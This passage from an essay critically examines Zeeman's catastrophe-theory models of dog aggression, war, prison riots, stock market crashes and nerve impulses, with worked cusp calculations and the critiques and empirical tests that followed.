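| 0 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| 4 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| 6 | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| 7 | 1.32 | −1.75 |
| 8 | 1, then −2 | −2 |
| 10 | −2.38 | −2.38 |

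As fear rises from 0 to 8, the dog becomes only a little less aggressive. Then the upper state vanishes, and the dog breaks off its attack and runs. It does not attack again until its fear drops to about 5.2.

The best argument for the model is in the middle rows. When rage and fear are both at 6, a dog in the model attacks if it was angry first and flees if it was frightened first. Zeeman himself said that predicting a dog's behaviour requires knowing the recent history of its emotions as well as their present level. This claim is much stronger than saying that dogs change their minds suddenly, and patient observation of a dog could show it to be false.

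The measurements are weaker than they look because the observer partly records the same thing twice, as a cause and as an effect. Snarling is one of the points on the behaviour scale, and a dog snarls by baring its teeth, which is also the sign used to measure rage. A fair test would need either another measure of rage or a fixed provocation to produce it.

The model also lacks a potential. In place of energy, Zeeman used a likelihood function, a curve that gives the probability of each kind of behaviour at given levels of rage and fear. When both are high, the curve has two peaks, and the model places the dog on one of them. But nothing in the curve keeps the dog there. If the dog chose its behaviour afresh from the curve every second, it would alternate between attacking and fleeing, whatever had happened earlier. To produce the memory shown in the table, Zeeman needed something to keep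 the dog on its current peak, so he proposed stable states of networks in the brain.

Zeeman called his models "phenomenological" and admitted that they did not yet explain behaviour. But his critics sometimes attacked the dog model as if he had offered it as an explanation.

### Fish, quarrels and self-pity

Zeeman applied the same surface to certain tropical fish that nest permanently on coral reefs, with the intruder's size and the distance from the nest as the controls. A fish that meets a larger fish far from its nest flees until it is within a certain distance of the nest, then turns to fight. A fish that starts at its nest chases the intruder out to a certain distance, then gives up. Zeeman deduced from the shape of the cusp that the first distance is shorter than the second, and that a larger intruder can come closer to the nest before the nesting fish fights.

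This model is better than the dog model, although it gets much less attention. An observer can measure both controls with a ruler, and neither is part of the behaviour the model is meant to explain. The prediction about the two distances is also precise enough for observations to disprove it.

Slow reactions could also explain the gap between the turning points. Suppose a fish swims at 50 centimetres a second and takes half a second to react. It turns 25 centimetres too late both on the way home and on the way out, so the two turning points lie 50 centimetres apart even if there is only one threshold. The two explanations can be distinguished by watching slower fish. At 10 centimetres a second, slow reactions would produce a gap of only 10 centimetres, but a gap due to a cusp would remain however slowly the fish swam.

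The human examples were looser. In Zeeman's model of a quarrel, the controls are anger and fear. As both rise, rational discussion gives way to either assertion or concession, and finally to either fury or tears. Zeeman concluded that it is best to state one's case and leave. In his model of self-pity, the controls are frustration and anxiety. He wrote that sympathy often fails to cure self-pity, but a sarcastic remark may raise frustration enough to tip the person into anger, from which they can return to calm.

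People may well recognise this, but the cusp does not explain why sympathy fails. In the same model, anything that lowers anxiety far enough also ends self-pity, and it can do so smoothly. Sympathy therefore fails in the model only if one assumes that it does not lower anxiety, and that assumption comes from everyday experience rather than from the cusp.

### Hawks, doves and the government between them

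Zeeman and the mathematician Carlos Isnard developed the war model. Threat and cost replace fear and rage as the controls, and the state is a nation's policy, which ranges from surrender and appeasement through neutrality and blockade to full-scale attack. They called their examples modest and hoped to interest social scientists. Their stated aim was to describe qualitatively the points at which a small change in a cause has a large effect.

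This model improves on the dog model in one respect, because it includes a mechanism that drives the state. When threat and cost are both high, public opinion divides into hawks, who want to attack, and doves, who want to surrender. The government keeps adjusting its policy to gain support. Support is therefore the negative of the potential, and the policy moves to the nearest local maximum of support.

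One can turn this into a calculation. Let the hawks' ideal policy be m and the doves' be −m, and let h be the hawks' share of the population. Suppose each camp's support for a policy falls off with distance d as e^(−d²/2). Total support for a policy x is then

S = h·e^(−(x − m)²/2) + (1 − h)·e^(−(x + m)²/2).

Setting the slope of S to zero gives the peaks and the trough between them:

ln(h/(1 − h)) = ln((m + x)/(m − x)) − 2mx.

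For small x, this becomes

x³ − 3m²(m² − 1)x ≈ (3m³/2)·ln(h/(1 − h)),

which is the cusp equation. The normal factor is the balance between hawks and doves, and the splitting factor grows with the distance between the camps. Support has two peaks only if m is greater than 1. So the war model is not an arbitrary picture. Quite simple assumptions about opinion do lead to a cusp.

Under the delay rule, a government fighting a war while hawks gradually turn into doves would keep fighting until the hawkish peak disappears. With the same assumptions as before, the exact equation gives the share of hawks at which that happens.

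| Ideal policies at ± m | Hawks' share when the war policy collapses |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 47% |
| 1.25 | 38% |
| 1.5 | 19% |
| 2 | 1.3% |

A government might plausibly fight on after losing its majority, but not with only 1.3 per cent of the public behind it, because a rival who promised peace would have replaced it long before. The model produces this implausible result because it assumes that a government considers only policies close to its present one. If the government also considers distant policies, or an opposition party does so on the voters' behalf, the switch comes near 50 per cent and there is hardly any hysteresis.

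Nor does the model specify how threat and cost change the number of hawks or the distance between the camps. Zeeman wrote that a nation may escalate a war as costs rise, up to a limit beyond which it may suddenly surrender. Whether a cusp allows this depends on details that he left open. Keep the threat fixed, and suppose each extra unit of cost c lowers a by 1 and raises b by a constant amount k. Differentiating x³ − bx = a gives

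(3x² − b)·dx = (kx − 1)·dc.

On the upper sheet, 3x² − b is positive, so as costs rise, a nation with x above 1/k becomes more warlike and one with x below 1/k becomes less so. Neither can cross x = 1/k, because x stops changing there. The upper state can vanish only after x has fallen to the edge of the fold. So with straight axes, a nation can escalate as costs rise or suddenly surrender, but it cannot do one after the other.

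Thom's theorem permits bending the axes, which removes the difficulty. But a modeller who bends them can no longer deduce from the cusp whether rising costs make a nation fight harder or start to give way. The cusp can be bent to fit either Zeeman's account of escalation followed by surrender or the opposite account.

### What Sussmann and Zahler objected to

Before the public dispute began, the Rutgers mathematician Hector Sussmann described his view of science as "neo-positivist, Popperian" in *Catastrophe Theory: A Preliminary Critical Study* (1976). The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it. Sussmann considered only applications in political science, sociology and economics, and he cited both the war and prison models.

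Two years later, Sussmann and Zahler (1978), in *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*, used the war model as their standard example. They argued that its catastrophes amount to no more than the fact that discontinuities exist, that it uses no deep mathematics, and that its hypotheses are ambiguous or far-fetched. They also thought that Thom's theorem was uninformative for applications in general and that better, simpler mathematical tools were available.

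The first of these objections is that the reasoning is circular. A modeller notices that nations go to war suddenly, chooses a surface with a jump in it, and then counts sudden wars as a success of the model. This does not test the model, because the modeller chose the surface to produce the jump.

The charge is weaker where a model yields something beyond what was put into it. For the fish, Zeeman assumed a sudden change from flight to attack and derived a difference between two distances, so the charge fails. For war, he matched each of the five signs of a cusp to something in the world, but the matches are loose. He saw bimodality in the split between hawks and doves, but the model had started from that split. He saw hysteresis in the delay before a nation declares war or surrenders, but a delay would occur without a cusp, because cabinets need time to argue and armies need time to mobilise.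 Strict hysteresis would mean that a nation goes to war at one level of threat and returns to peace only at a much lower level. That is hard to observe, since the war itself changes both the threat and the cost.

The fourth match yields a real prediction, but the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 counts against it. Zeeman identified the inaccessible middle with negotiation and compromise, which should therefore be impossible when threat and cost are both high. During the crisis, both were about as high as they have ever been. Yet the United States chose a blockade, which Zeeman places between neutrality and full-scale attack, and the crisis ended in a negotiated settlement. A defender could reply that threat and cost had not reached the divided region. Nobody can show that this is wrong without a scale for either, so the complaint about ambiguous hypotheses is entirely justified here.

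The example of the two camps needed only calculus, which also identified the normal and splitting factors. Thom's theorem could not have identified them. So Sussmann and Zahler were right that simpler tools are enough, at least once somebody has written down how opinion works. The theorem does give a reason to expect that a different formula for support, with the same two camps, would also lead to a cusp.

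The defenders thought the critics had been careless. Poston (1978), in *On deducing the presence of catastrophes*, noted that letters to *Nature* had pointed out many errors and misquotations in another of the pair's articles, and that Zahler's reply contained some new ones. Those complaints bear on how carefully the pair read their sources, but they don't give the war model a way to measure threat.

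Stewart's 1983 overview conceded that most of the social models were "qualitative and speculative". He attributed this to the subject's history rather than to anything inherent in it, and said that a small but growing number of researchers were testing their models against data. Rummel's *A Catastrophe Theory Model of the Conflict Helix, with Tests* took this approach to war and peace. It treats conflict and cooperation as two separate equilibria. A gap builds up between what people expect and the actual balance of power, and a minor event then triggers a jump from one equilibrium to the other. This explains why some large wars have small causes, because any push is enough near a fold. But if almost any event can trigger the jump, the gap has to be measured before the war rather than inferred from it.

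### Two humps without a cusp

Zeeman made one claim stronger than his remarks about description when he wrote that one can deduce the shape of the entire surface from behaviour being bimodal at some settings of the controls. This is false, as a hypothetical group of dogs is enough to show.

Suppose 50 of the dogs are bold and 50 are timid. With rage and fear both at 6, the bold dogs score around 2 on the behaviour scale and the timid ones around −2, each group with a standard deviation of 0.5. Only about two dogs will score between −1 and 1, so a histogram of the scores has two humps with almost nothing between them, much as a cusp would produce. Yet each dog has only one stable response to each combination of rage and fear, and that response may change smoothly, without jumps, as the emotions change.

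Another kennel could hold 100 identical dogs that each attack or flee at random with equal probability, and its histogram would look the same. To separate the three explanations, an experimenter has to bring the same dog to the same point by two routes.

| Explanation | Anger first, then fear | Fear first, then anger |
|---|---|---|
| Cusp with the delay rule | Attacks | Flees |
| Bold and timid dogs | Bold dogs attack, timid dogs flee | The same dogs attack and flee |
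| Random choice | Attacks half the time | Attacks half the time |

Surveying more dogs once each would not help, and the same goes for nations. As an example of divergence, Zeeman cited two equally strong countries with similarly divided publics, one of which grows aggressive while the other gives in. But differences in their constitutions or leaders would produce the same split without any cusp.

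### Gartree prison

Prison riots were a pressing problem in Britain at the time. Writing in the *Prison Service Journal* after the Brixton riots of 1981, Philip Wheatley, an assistant prison governor, listed serious disorders since 1969 at Parkhurst, Gartree, Hull and Wormwood Scrubs. He complained that there had been little open critical analysis of how and why they happened.

Zeeman modelled prison disturbances with C. Hall, P. J. Harrison, H. Marriage and P. Shapland. The Directorate of Psychological Services in London published their 20-page report, *A model for prison disturbances*, in 1975. Zeeman gave a short account, "Prison disturbances" (1976), in the proceedings of a Seattle conference. The full paper, "A model for institutional disturbances", appeared in a journal of mathematical and statistical psychology in 1976.

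The state variable is the level of disorder. Tension is the normal factor and alienation the splitting factor. The researchers measured tension by adding up reports of sickness, applications to see the governor and visits to welfare staff. They measured alienation by adding the number of punishments to the number of prisoners in segregation. Prisons already collect these figures, so nobody had to question the prisoners or rate their mood.

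In the cusp model, disorder grows steadily with tension when alienation is low, so staff can see trouble coming. If alienation is high, the prison stays fairly quiet as tension mounts and then erupts, and calm does not return until tension has fallen far below the level at which the riot began. A governor can make the eruption smaller by reducing alienation. In the normal form, lowering b from 3 to 0.75 cuts the upward jump from 3 units of x to 1.5, and narrows the gap between the tension levels at which disorder jumps up and back down from 4 units of a to 0.5.

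Unlike the earlier social models, the prison riot model used numerical data. The operational researcher Jonathan Rosenhead still attacked it in *New Scientist* in 1976, and Sussmann and Zahler included it in their wider critique. The objections concern its variables and statistics.

Punishment and segregation are an odd measure of alienation because staff impose them on prisoners, and do so more often after a disturbance. A riot will therefore raise measured alienation even if the prisoners feel exactly as they did before. On a graph, the riot itself will move the prison into the region where a cusp predicts riots. Guarding against this would require using only figures from before each outbreak, and even then a series of small incidents could drive up punishments before a large one.

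The measure of tension can also be wrong in the opposite direction. In a hypothetical week, there are 40 reports of sickness, 30 applications to the governor and 20 welfare visits, a total of 90. After a disturbance, staff lock the prisoners in their cells, and applications and visits fall by half. The total drops to 65, so tension appears to have fallen by more than a quarter even though the prisoners are probably angrier. An outbreak of influenza would raise the total even if the prisoners were no angrier.

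Adding the counts with equal weight is an arbitrary choice. For example, a week with 60 sickness reports, 20 applications and 10 visits would total 90, and a week with 40, 30 and 15 would total 85, so the first week looks more tense. If each application counts double, the totals become 110 and 115, and the second week looks more tense. In the model, an outbreak occurs when tension crosses a threshold, so changing the weights can change when the outbreak occurs, or whether it occurs at all.

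Thom's theorem allows smooth changes of coordinates, such as stretching a scale, which lose no information. Adding three counts together does lose information, so the theorem doesn't solve this problem. Two weeks with the same total may differ in real tension, and no relabelling of the total can separate them.

### Can a cusp fit any set of points?

Anyone using the model has to decide where to place the cusp on the graph of tension and alienation. As late as 1983, Johnson and Lacher, who directed the project for which Stewart wrote his overview, reported that practically nothing had been done on the statistics of elementary catastrophes. Researchers therefore had to place the cusp by judgement, with no standard procedure for estimating its position or the uncertainty in that estimate.

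The modeller has a good deal of freedom in placing the cusp. Suppose a and b are each linear functions of tension and alienation, with three coefficients each. Only five of the six coefficients affect the position of the cusp, because multiplying a by 8 and b by 4 leaves the curve 4b³ = 27a² unchanged. With five adjustable numbers, one can often run the edges of a cusp through five separate outbreaks. If a prison has had five riots or fewer, finding them on the edges is therefore very weak evidence for the model.

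That still falls short of Sussmann and Zahler's claim that one can fit a surface to any set of points, because the model must also fit the weeks without riots. If a year's record includes five riots, then in the other 47 weeks the prison must not cross an edge where the model predicts a jump. As long as tension raises a and does not change b, the cusp also rules out disorder falling while tension rises and alienation stays the same. Nor can a prison settle at three distinct levels of disorder under the same conditions.

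The Gartree model could be refuted, unlike the war model. It also meets reasonably well the standards that Johnson and Lacher later proposed for new projects. They wanted a model with named variables, an argument for its plausibility, and a statement of which variables the researchers would measure and how. They also warned against confusing a model with reality and against hoping to solve a major problem with little effort. The Gartree team named their variables and found figures for them, but the figures were two sums of routine statistics, which is perhaps rather little effort for such a hard problem.

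Boutot (1993), in *Catastrophe theory and its critics*, defended the theory on different grounds. He conceded that its practical results were limited and argued that its value lies more in understanding reality than in acting on it. That defence may suit Thom's work on embryos, but it is little use for the Gartree study, which addressed a practical problem for the people who ran the prison.

The researchers could have run a stricter test with the same kind of records by setting the weights and the position of the cusp from the Gartree data, then applying both unchanged to another prison, such as Hull in the months before its 1976 riot. They would also have needed to count false alarms. Wheatley's list contains five serious disorders in about a decade. If ten prisons were at risk over that period, there were about 5,200 prison-weeks, and a warning that went off wrongly in only 5 per cent of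 them would produce about 260 false alarms for at most five true ones. Blackburn-Line, in *Chaos in Prison*, later reviewed explanations ranging from poor food and idleness to theories of collective behaviour, and found that researchers still could not explain or predict prison riots.

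## Zeeman's model of stock market crashes

Researchers have had far more data for testing Zeeman's model of the stock market than for testing the prison riot model, because riots are rare and stock exchanges publish prices every day. Zeeman published the stock market model in 1974 in "On the unstable behaviour of stock exchanges", which Rosser lists as the earliest application of catastrophe theory in economics. Critics soon dismissed the model, but its main idea became respectable after the crash of October 1987.

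### Fundamentalists and chartists

Zeeman divided traders into two groups, fundamentalists and chartists. Fundamentalists estimate what a share is worth from its dividends, earnings and similar information, then buy when the price is below that value and sell when it is above. Chartists ignore value and follow trends, so they buy when the price is rising and sell when it is falling.

The state variable x is the rate of change of a share price index, which is positive in a rising ("bull") market and negative in a falling ("bear") market. The normal factor a is the fundamentalists' excess demand, meaning the amount of stock they want to buy minus the amount they want to sell. The splitting factor depends on C, the proportion of the market that chartists hold. The equation is

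x³ − (C − C₀)x = a,

where C₀ is the proportion of chartists above which two stable states become possible. This is the usual cusp equation with b = C − C₀.

As Hommes (2005) explains in *Heterogeneous Agent Models in Economics and Finance*, Zeeman started from seven hypotheses about traders and used Thom's theorem to show that a cusp is the simplest typical model that satisfies them. One hypothesis was that a market with few chartists responds smoothly to the fundamentalists' demand, and another was that many chartists make the market unstable. So Zeeman assumed that the mix of traders affects stability, rather than deriving it from the theorem.

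Zeeman was less sure how to measure the splitting factor. In his 1976 article, he suggested only that it might be related to how much stock speculators hold compared with long-term investors.

### From boom to crash and back

Unlike rage and fear in the dog model, which change for outside reasons, the controls in the market model also respond to the state. A rising index attracts chartists, so b grows. After a long rise, fundamentalists decide that shares are overpriced and start to sell, so a falls. A falling index has the opposite effects.

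Zeeman assumed that x responds to the controls much faster than the controls respond to x. Barunik and Vosvrda (2009), in *Can a stochastic cusp catastrophe model explain stock market crashes?*, justify this by noting that fundamentalists may need weeks or months of research before changing their minds. Thom's theorem applies only to the fast part of the model, because the whole loop returns to its starting point and a system that always moves downhill cannot do that.

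The table follows one cycle, with invented values for the two controls.

| Stage | b | a | x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm market | −1 | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| Chartists arrive | 1 | 0.5 | 1.19 |
| Boom | 2 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Fundamentalists sell | 2.5 | −1 | 1.32 |
| Crash | 3 | −2 | 1, then −2 |
| Chartists leave | 1 | −1 | −1.32 |
| Fall slows | −1 | −0.5 | −0.42 |
| Bottom | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |

During the boom, the index keeps rising after fundamentalists stop buying because chartists buy in their place. At b = 3 and a = −2, the upper state disappears and the index switches from rising to falling fast. In Zeeman's account, any event that reduces demand enough can push the market past this point, so minor news may set off a crash.

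The fall then drives chartists out. By the time fundamentalists start buying again, b is below zero and the market has only one stable state, so it recovers smoothly. This was how Zeeman explained why markets fall suddenly but don't rise suddenly.

He also concluded that a larger share of speculators makes a crash more severe. At the edge, x drops from √(b/3) to −2√(b/3), so raising b from 3 to 12 doubles the drop from 3 to 6. But it also raises from 2 to 16 the amount of selling needed to start the crash, so under the delay rule a larger share of speculators also postpones the crash.

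The smooth recovery depends on chartists leaving before fundamentalists return. If b instead falls only to 2, x jumps from −0.82 to 1.63 when the fundamentalists' demand reaches 1.09, which is an upward crash. The shape of the cusp allows either kind of recovery, so Zeeman's smooth one comes from his assumptions about how quickly each group reacts. Upward crashes sometimes happen. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 9 per cent and recovered within minutes.

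The model also does not fit the weeks before a crash well. On the upper sheet, x is still positive when the market reaches the edge, so the index should be rising until the moment it crashes. But in 1987 the American market peaked in August and declined gradually before it plunged on 19 October. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger found a similar "period of distress" in many earlier bubbles. Rosser extended the model in 1997 to include this period by replacing the cusp with the butterfly, which allows a third stable state but needs two more controls.

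### Do trend-followers have to be irrational?

This was the only economic model that Zahler and Sussmann criticised in their 1977 attack. According to Rosser, they called it "unscientific" because its chartists would not have rational expectations. Traders with rational expectations use all the relevant information and make no systematic errors in their forecasts. Zeeman's chartists make a systematic error because they are still buying when the crash comes.

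Rosser finds this charge ridiculous in retrospect, and explains that economists' enthusiasm for rational expectations was near its peak in 1977. He is right that a scientific model can include people who make mistakes. Hommes adds that perfect rationality would eliminate trade. If all traders are rational and know that the others are too, nobody can profit from private information, because an offer to buy reveals that the buyer has good news. Yet real exchanges have an enormous volume of trade every day.

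Foresight does cause a problem for the timing of the crash, though. If traders could observe both controls and knew that at b = 3 the crash comes at a = −2, nobody would want to hold shares at a = −1.9. They would sell before then, and traders who expected this would sell even earlier. The delay rule therefore requires traders who do not know where the edge is, or who each expect to sell before the others.

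In *Critique and comment. Zeeman's unstable stock exchange*, Weintraub (1983) showed that Zeeman's model is equivalent to a standard economic model in which price movements amplify themselves. He concluded that the catastrophe depended on a hidden assumption of irrational behaviour. Rosser reports two further arguments. The first was that chartists would need an upward-sloping demand curve, buying more of a share at a higher price, but the economist George Stigler had argued in 1948 that no real case of such a curve had ever been found. The second was that there was no evidence that traders expect tomorrow's price to depend on past prices.

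Rosser answers the first argument by saying that a chartist's demand curve shifts as the price moves. A chartist may buy at a price of 100 if the price has just risen from 90, and sell at 100 if it has just fallen from 110. No single curve relating demand to price can describe both trades, so Stigler's claim about the slope of such curves is irrelevant.

Evidence against the second argument came from surveys, mostly after Weintraub wrote. Hommes reviews work by the economists Jeffrey Frankel and Kenneth Froot on the forecasts of currency traders and bankers. Over periods of up to a month, respondents expected a recent exchange-rate movement to continue by 5 to 13 per cent of its size, but over six months to a year they expected 7 to 38 per cent of it to reverse. Frankel and Froot imagined each respondent planning to follow the trend a little longer and get out before everyone else. In a separate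 survey of chief currency dealers in London, at least 90 per cent gave some weight to charts of past prices.

The mix of methods can also change quickly, as Zeeman's splitting factor requires. In 1978, 19 currency forecasting services reported using fundamentals and 3 reported using charts. By 1985, 5 used fundamentals and 15 used charts. These surveys show that professionals follow trends, but they cover currencies rather than shares. They also suggest that Zeeman's two groups may be the same people looking at different periods.

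Trend followers do not necessarily lose money, either. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that speculators who destabilise a market must on average buy high and sell low, and so lose money. But William Brock and colleagues tested 26 common charting rules on the Dow Jones index from 1897 to 1986 and found that they could produce significantly positive returns.

### What changed after 1987

In 1986 the economist Fischer Black suggested in his presidential address to the American Finance Association that "noise traders", who do not trade on real information about value, might exist. On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index fell by 22 per cent, and economists found it hard to explain the fall with a model in which all traders are alike and rational. In 1989, David Cutler, James Poterba and Lawrence Summers showed that the largest movements in American share prices since 1941 had not come on the days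 with the most important news.

Models with several kinds of trader then became common. For example, *Heterogeneous Expectations, Dynamics, and Stability of Markets* (Lasselle, Svizzero and Tisdell, 2003) studies price movements and stability in a market where fundamentalists and chartists expect different prices. Rosser notes that papers on such models increasingly cite Zeeman, though few use catastrophe theory.

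According to Rosser, the later models support Zeeman's idea that the mix of traders affects stability. They do not show that the market follows a cusp, since a linear model can produce the same effect. Suppose chartists push tomorrow's price up by c times today's rise, and fundamentalists pull it toward the share's true value by a tenth of today's gap. If c is 0.5, a disturbance dies out. If c is 1.1, the price swings above and below the true value, and the swings grow about elevenfold every 50 days. This market becomes unstable when chartists are strong enough, but it has only one equilibrium and no folds or hysteresis.

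Harré, Harris and McCallum (2019), in *Singularities and Catastrophes in Economics*, likewise conclude that catastrophe theory never gained a lasting following in economics. They add that some recent analyses of asset markets start from the cusp potential, so it is still worth asking whether the cusp fits the data.

### Fitting a cusp to crashes

Barunik and Vosvrda fitted a cusp with random noise to the daily returns of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, for 1987–88 and 2001–02. These periods include Black Monday (19 October 1987) and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their main measure for the fundamentalists was the trading volume in rising shares divided by the volume in falling shares. For the chartists, they used the put/call ratio, which is the volume of options that gain when the market falls divided by the volume of those that gain when it rises.

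They compared the cusp with a straight line and with a logistic curve, which is smooth and S-shaped. The straight line fit poorly in both periods, so the more important comparison was between the cusp and the logistic curve.

Barunik and Kukacka (2013), in *Realizing stock market crashes*, extended the test to nearly 27 years of data, from February 1984 to November 2010. The usual method of fitting a cusp assumes constant noise, but markets have calm and turbulent periods, so they divided each day's return by that day's volatility, estimated from five-minute price changes. When they added changing volatility to data simulated from a known cusp, the usual method gave a constant of about −7 in the splitting factor instead of −1.

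The table gives results for the version closest to Zeeman's, in which the volume ratio affects only the normal factor and the put/call ratio affects only the splitting factor. The score is the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises a model for extra coefficients. A lower score is better, but scores are comparable only within a row.

| Study and data | Cusp | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
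| Barunik and Vosvrda, 1987–88 | 663 | 850 |
| Barunik and Vosvrda, 2001–02 | 672 | 519 |
| Barunik and Kukacka, 1984–2010, adjusted for volatility | 9,534 | 11,851 |
| Barunik and Kukacka, 1984–2010, unadjusted | 16,420 | 11,359 |
| Barunik and Kukacka, half a year around the 1987 crash, adjusted | 220 | 252 |
| Barunik and Kukacka, half a year around the 2008 crash, adjusted | 246 | 224 |

The cusp model has the best score for 1987 but not for 2001 or 2008. A version of the 2008 model with more coefficients scored 225, about the same as the logistic curve. Both pairs of researchers concluded that forces inside the market caused the 1987 crash. They attributed the other two crashes to outside causes, the September 11 attacks in 2001 and possibly the collapse of the housing bubble in 2008.

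That conclusion is stronger than the scores justify. In Zeeman's model, an outside event can push the market past the threshold for a crash, so an outside cause is not evidence against a cusp. A better logistic fit also doesn't show that the cause came from outside, since traders inside a market can produce a smooth, steep response too.

### How much of the fit is due to one day?

A more serious problem is that the evidence for a second stable state in 1987–88 comes from a single day. The coefficients for those years put one stable state close to a daily return of zero and the other at a loss of roughly 18 per cent a day. Only Black Monday, when the S&P 500 fell by 20.5 per cent, was near the lower state. The next largest fall, 8.3 per cent a week later, was close to the unstable middle, where the market is supposed to be least likely to settle.

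A loss of 18 per cent a day also makes no sense as a bear market in Zeeman's model. His controls take weeks or months to change, so after a crash the index should stay near the lower state for some time. Five days at that rate would wipe out 63 per cent of the market's value, but the market recovered its losses and ended 1987 higher than it began. Measuring x over months instead of days would be closer to what Zeeman meant by a bear market, but these studies did not test that version.

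The put/call ratio also contributed very little. Barunik and Vosvrda's larger model of 1987–88, which used five measures as controls, explained 76 per cent of the variation in returns. Removing the put/call ratio left that figure unchanged and slightly improved the model's score, from 650 to 642 (lower is better). This is not surprising, because the ratio does not measure the amount of speculation. If speculators bought twice as many puts and twice as many calls, it would stay the same.

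Removing the volume ratio, by contrast, cut the explained variation to 39 per cent. But the volume ratio is almost another measure of the return, because when the index falls sharply, most shares fall, so most of the trading is in falling shares. The dog model has the same weakness, because bared teeth counted both as a sign of rage and as part of snarling.

Adjusting for volatility causes a different problem because it removes most of the crash that the cusp was supposed to explain. A crash day is extremely volatile, so dividing by volatility makes its fall look much smaller. In the data for 1984–2010, the worst day is more than 19 standard deviations below the average before the adjustment, but no day is more than 4 standard deviations below it afterward.

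The cusp fits the adjusted data better than the logistic curve does, even though the fitted market has only one stable state on an ordinary day. Jumps require a positive b, but in the model fitted to the whole period, the constant in b is −1.33, and average values of the controls hardly change it. Only days with a huge rise in trading volume might have two stable states.

Barunik and Kukacka also fitted the model to half-year periods, each starting one month after the last. The put/call ratio had a statistically significant effect on the splitting factor until 1996, but mostly not afterwards. The cusp fitted better than the logistic curve until 2003. From then until about 2009, the logistic curve did as well or better, although this period includes four of the six largest one-day falls in the data. In most of the half-year periods, a test for bimodality could not rule out a distribution with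 a single peak.

Neither study predicted a crash. Both fitted their models after the event, using control variables from the same days as the returns. Barunik and Kukacka reported how well the model fitted each period, but not whether each half-year's coefficients could forecast the following month. They cite a 2007 study of emerging-market currencies by Koh, Fong and Chan, which found some predictive ability in a related measure, the sign of 27a² − 4b³. A negative value means that the market is inside the cusp, where a jump is possible, but does not show when one would happen.

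## Models of heartbeats, nerves, embryos and insect outbreaks

Zeeman expected catastrophe theory to have its most important uses in biology and the social sciences. Biologists can often repeat an event many times, or remove one cause and leave the rest alone. Researchers studying riots and stock markets usually can't, so it is clearer which of the biological models worked. Zeeman's model of the nerve impulse failed. A model of the embryo that he developed with the biologist Jonathan Cooke is still in the textbooks, although its most successful prediction depends little on catastrophe theory.

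### A jump out and a smooth return

Zeeman published equations for the heartbeat and the nerve impulse in 1972. Jones (1975) reports in *The Application of Catastrophe Theory to Ecological Systems* that Zeeman started from three observations. The heart and the nerve each have a stable resting state. A stimulus above a certain threshold triggers a fast movement away from rest. The system then returns to rest, with a second jump in the heart but smoothly in the nerve. Zeeman looked for the simplest equations that behave this way and left the chemistry until later.

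Suckley and Biktashev (2003), in *Comparison of Asymptotics of Heart and Nerve Excitability*, set out the simplest version of each model. In the letters used for the cusp so far, and with the resting value of x set at 1, the heart equations are

ε·dx/dt = a + x − x³

da/dt = 1 − x.

Here x is the length of a muscle fibre and a is the electrical and chemical signal that controls it. Because ε is small, x changes much faster than a. The first equation is the cusp with the splitting factor fixed at 1, so it has two folds, at a = −0.385 and a = 0.385.

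At rest the fibre is relaxed, with x = 1 and a = 0. A signal from the heart's pacemaker pushes a below −0.385, the relaxed state vanishes, and the fibre contracts as x jumps to about −1.15. Since x is now less than 1, a slowly rises. At a = 0.385 the contracted state vanishes, x jumps back to 1.15, and the fibre drifts to rest.

With only one control, the way back always leads over a fold, so the return is always a jump. To get a smooth return for the nerve, Zeeman let the splitting factor b change as well:

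ε·dx/dt = a + bx − x³

da/dt = 1 − b

db/dt = 2(x − b).

The nerve rests at x = 1, a = 0 and b = 1. If a stimulus pushes x below 0, x continues to −1. Then b falls and a rises, moving the nerve towards the tip of the cusp. If the nerve passes round the tip, where b is negative and there are no folds, x can climb back without a jump.

Whether the nerve gets round the tip depends on where it starts. If a stimulus pushes x straight below 0 from rest, the equations bring the nerve to a fold at b = 0.36, where x jumps from −0.35 to 0.69. This jump is about half the size of the first, so the return is not smooth. Suckley and Biktashev started from a = −0.25 and b = 0.8 instead, and x returned fairly smoothly, passing very close to the tip. They note that a small change in the starting point can bring the jump back. The cusp makes a smooth return possible, but the slow equations for a and b determine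 whether it happens, and Thom's theorem does not help in choosing those equations.

### What Hodgkin and Huxley measured

Twenty years earlier, the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley had built a model of the nerve impulse from measurements on the giant axon of the squid, a nerve fibre thick enough to hold electrodes. They used a technique called the voltage clamp, in which an electronic circuit holds the voltage across the fibre's membrane at a chosen value and measures the current this takes. According to *Spark or Sound*, they wanted to know whether changes in the membrane's permeability to sodium and potassium were both necessary and sufficient for an impulse.

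The Hodgkin–Huxley model has four variables, the voltage and three "gates" (m, h and n) that range from 0 to 1. The membrane's sodium conductance is 120m³h and its potassium conductance is 36n⁴. At a fixed voltage, each gate settles at a single value, which changes smoothly with voltage. When the voltage rises, m opens quickly and lets sodium in, which raises the voltage further and opens m more. This loop produces the sudden start of the impulse. The slower gates then end it, as h shuts off the sodium and n lets potassium out.

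Hodgkin and Huxley did not know how the ions crossed the membrane. *Thinking About the Nerve Impulse* points out that they looked for equations that fitted the data and were simple enough to calculate with, and that they called the result an empirical description. So they cannot have succeeded simply because they explained the impulse while Zeeman only described it. But each term in their equations stands for a current that experimenters can measure separately, so they could find a mistake in one term without looking at the whole impulse.

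Jones wrote in 1975 that Zeeman's alternative to the Hodgkin–Huxley equations was simpler, relied on fewer ad hoc assumptions and predicted the nerve's behaviour better. Sussmann and Zahler argued in their hundred-page critique, *Catastrophe theory as applied to the social and biological sciences* (1978), that it made wrong predictions. Stewart and A. E. R. Woodcock answered them in a paper on Zeeman's nerve equations.

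The voltage clamp is a good way to judge the dispute because it tests the parts of a model separately. The simple equations above fail this test whichever variable represents the voltage.

- Suppose the voltage is −x, as Suckley and Biktashev assume. If a clamp holds x at 0, b settles at 0 and a then rises at a constant rate for ever. The current needed to hold the voltage therefore grows without limit. In the squid axon it settles within milliseconds.
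- Suppose the voltage is the normal factor a. A clamp that moves a from 0 to −0.14 leaves x at 0.75, but one that moves it to −0.16 sends x to −0.35. The clamped nerve would still have a threshold. In a real axon the gates respond smoothly to the clamped voltage, because the clamp has broken the loop that creates the threshold.

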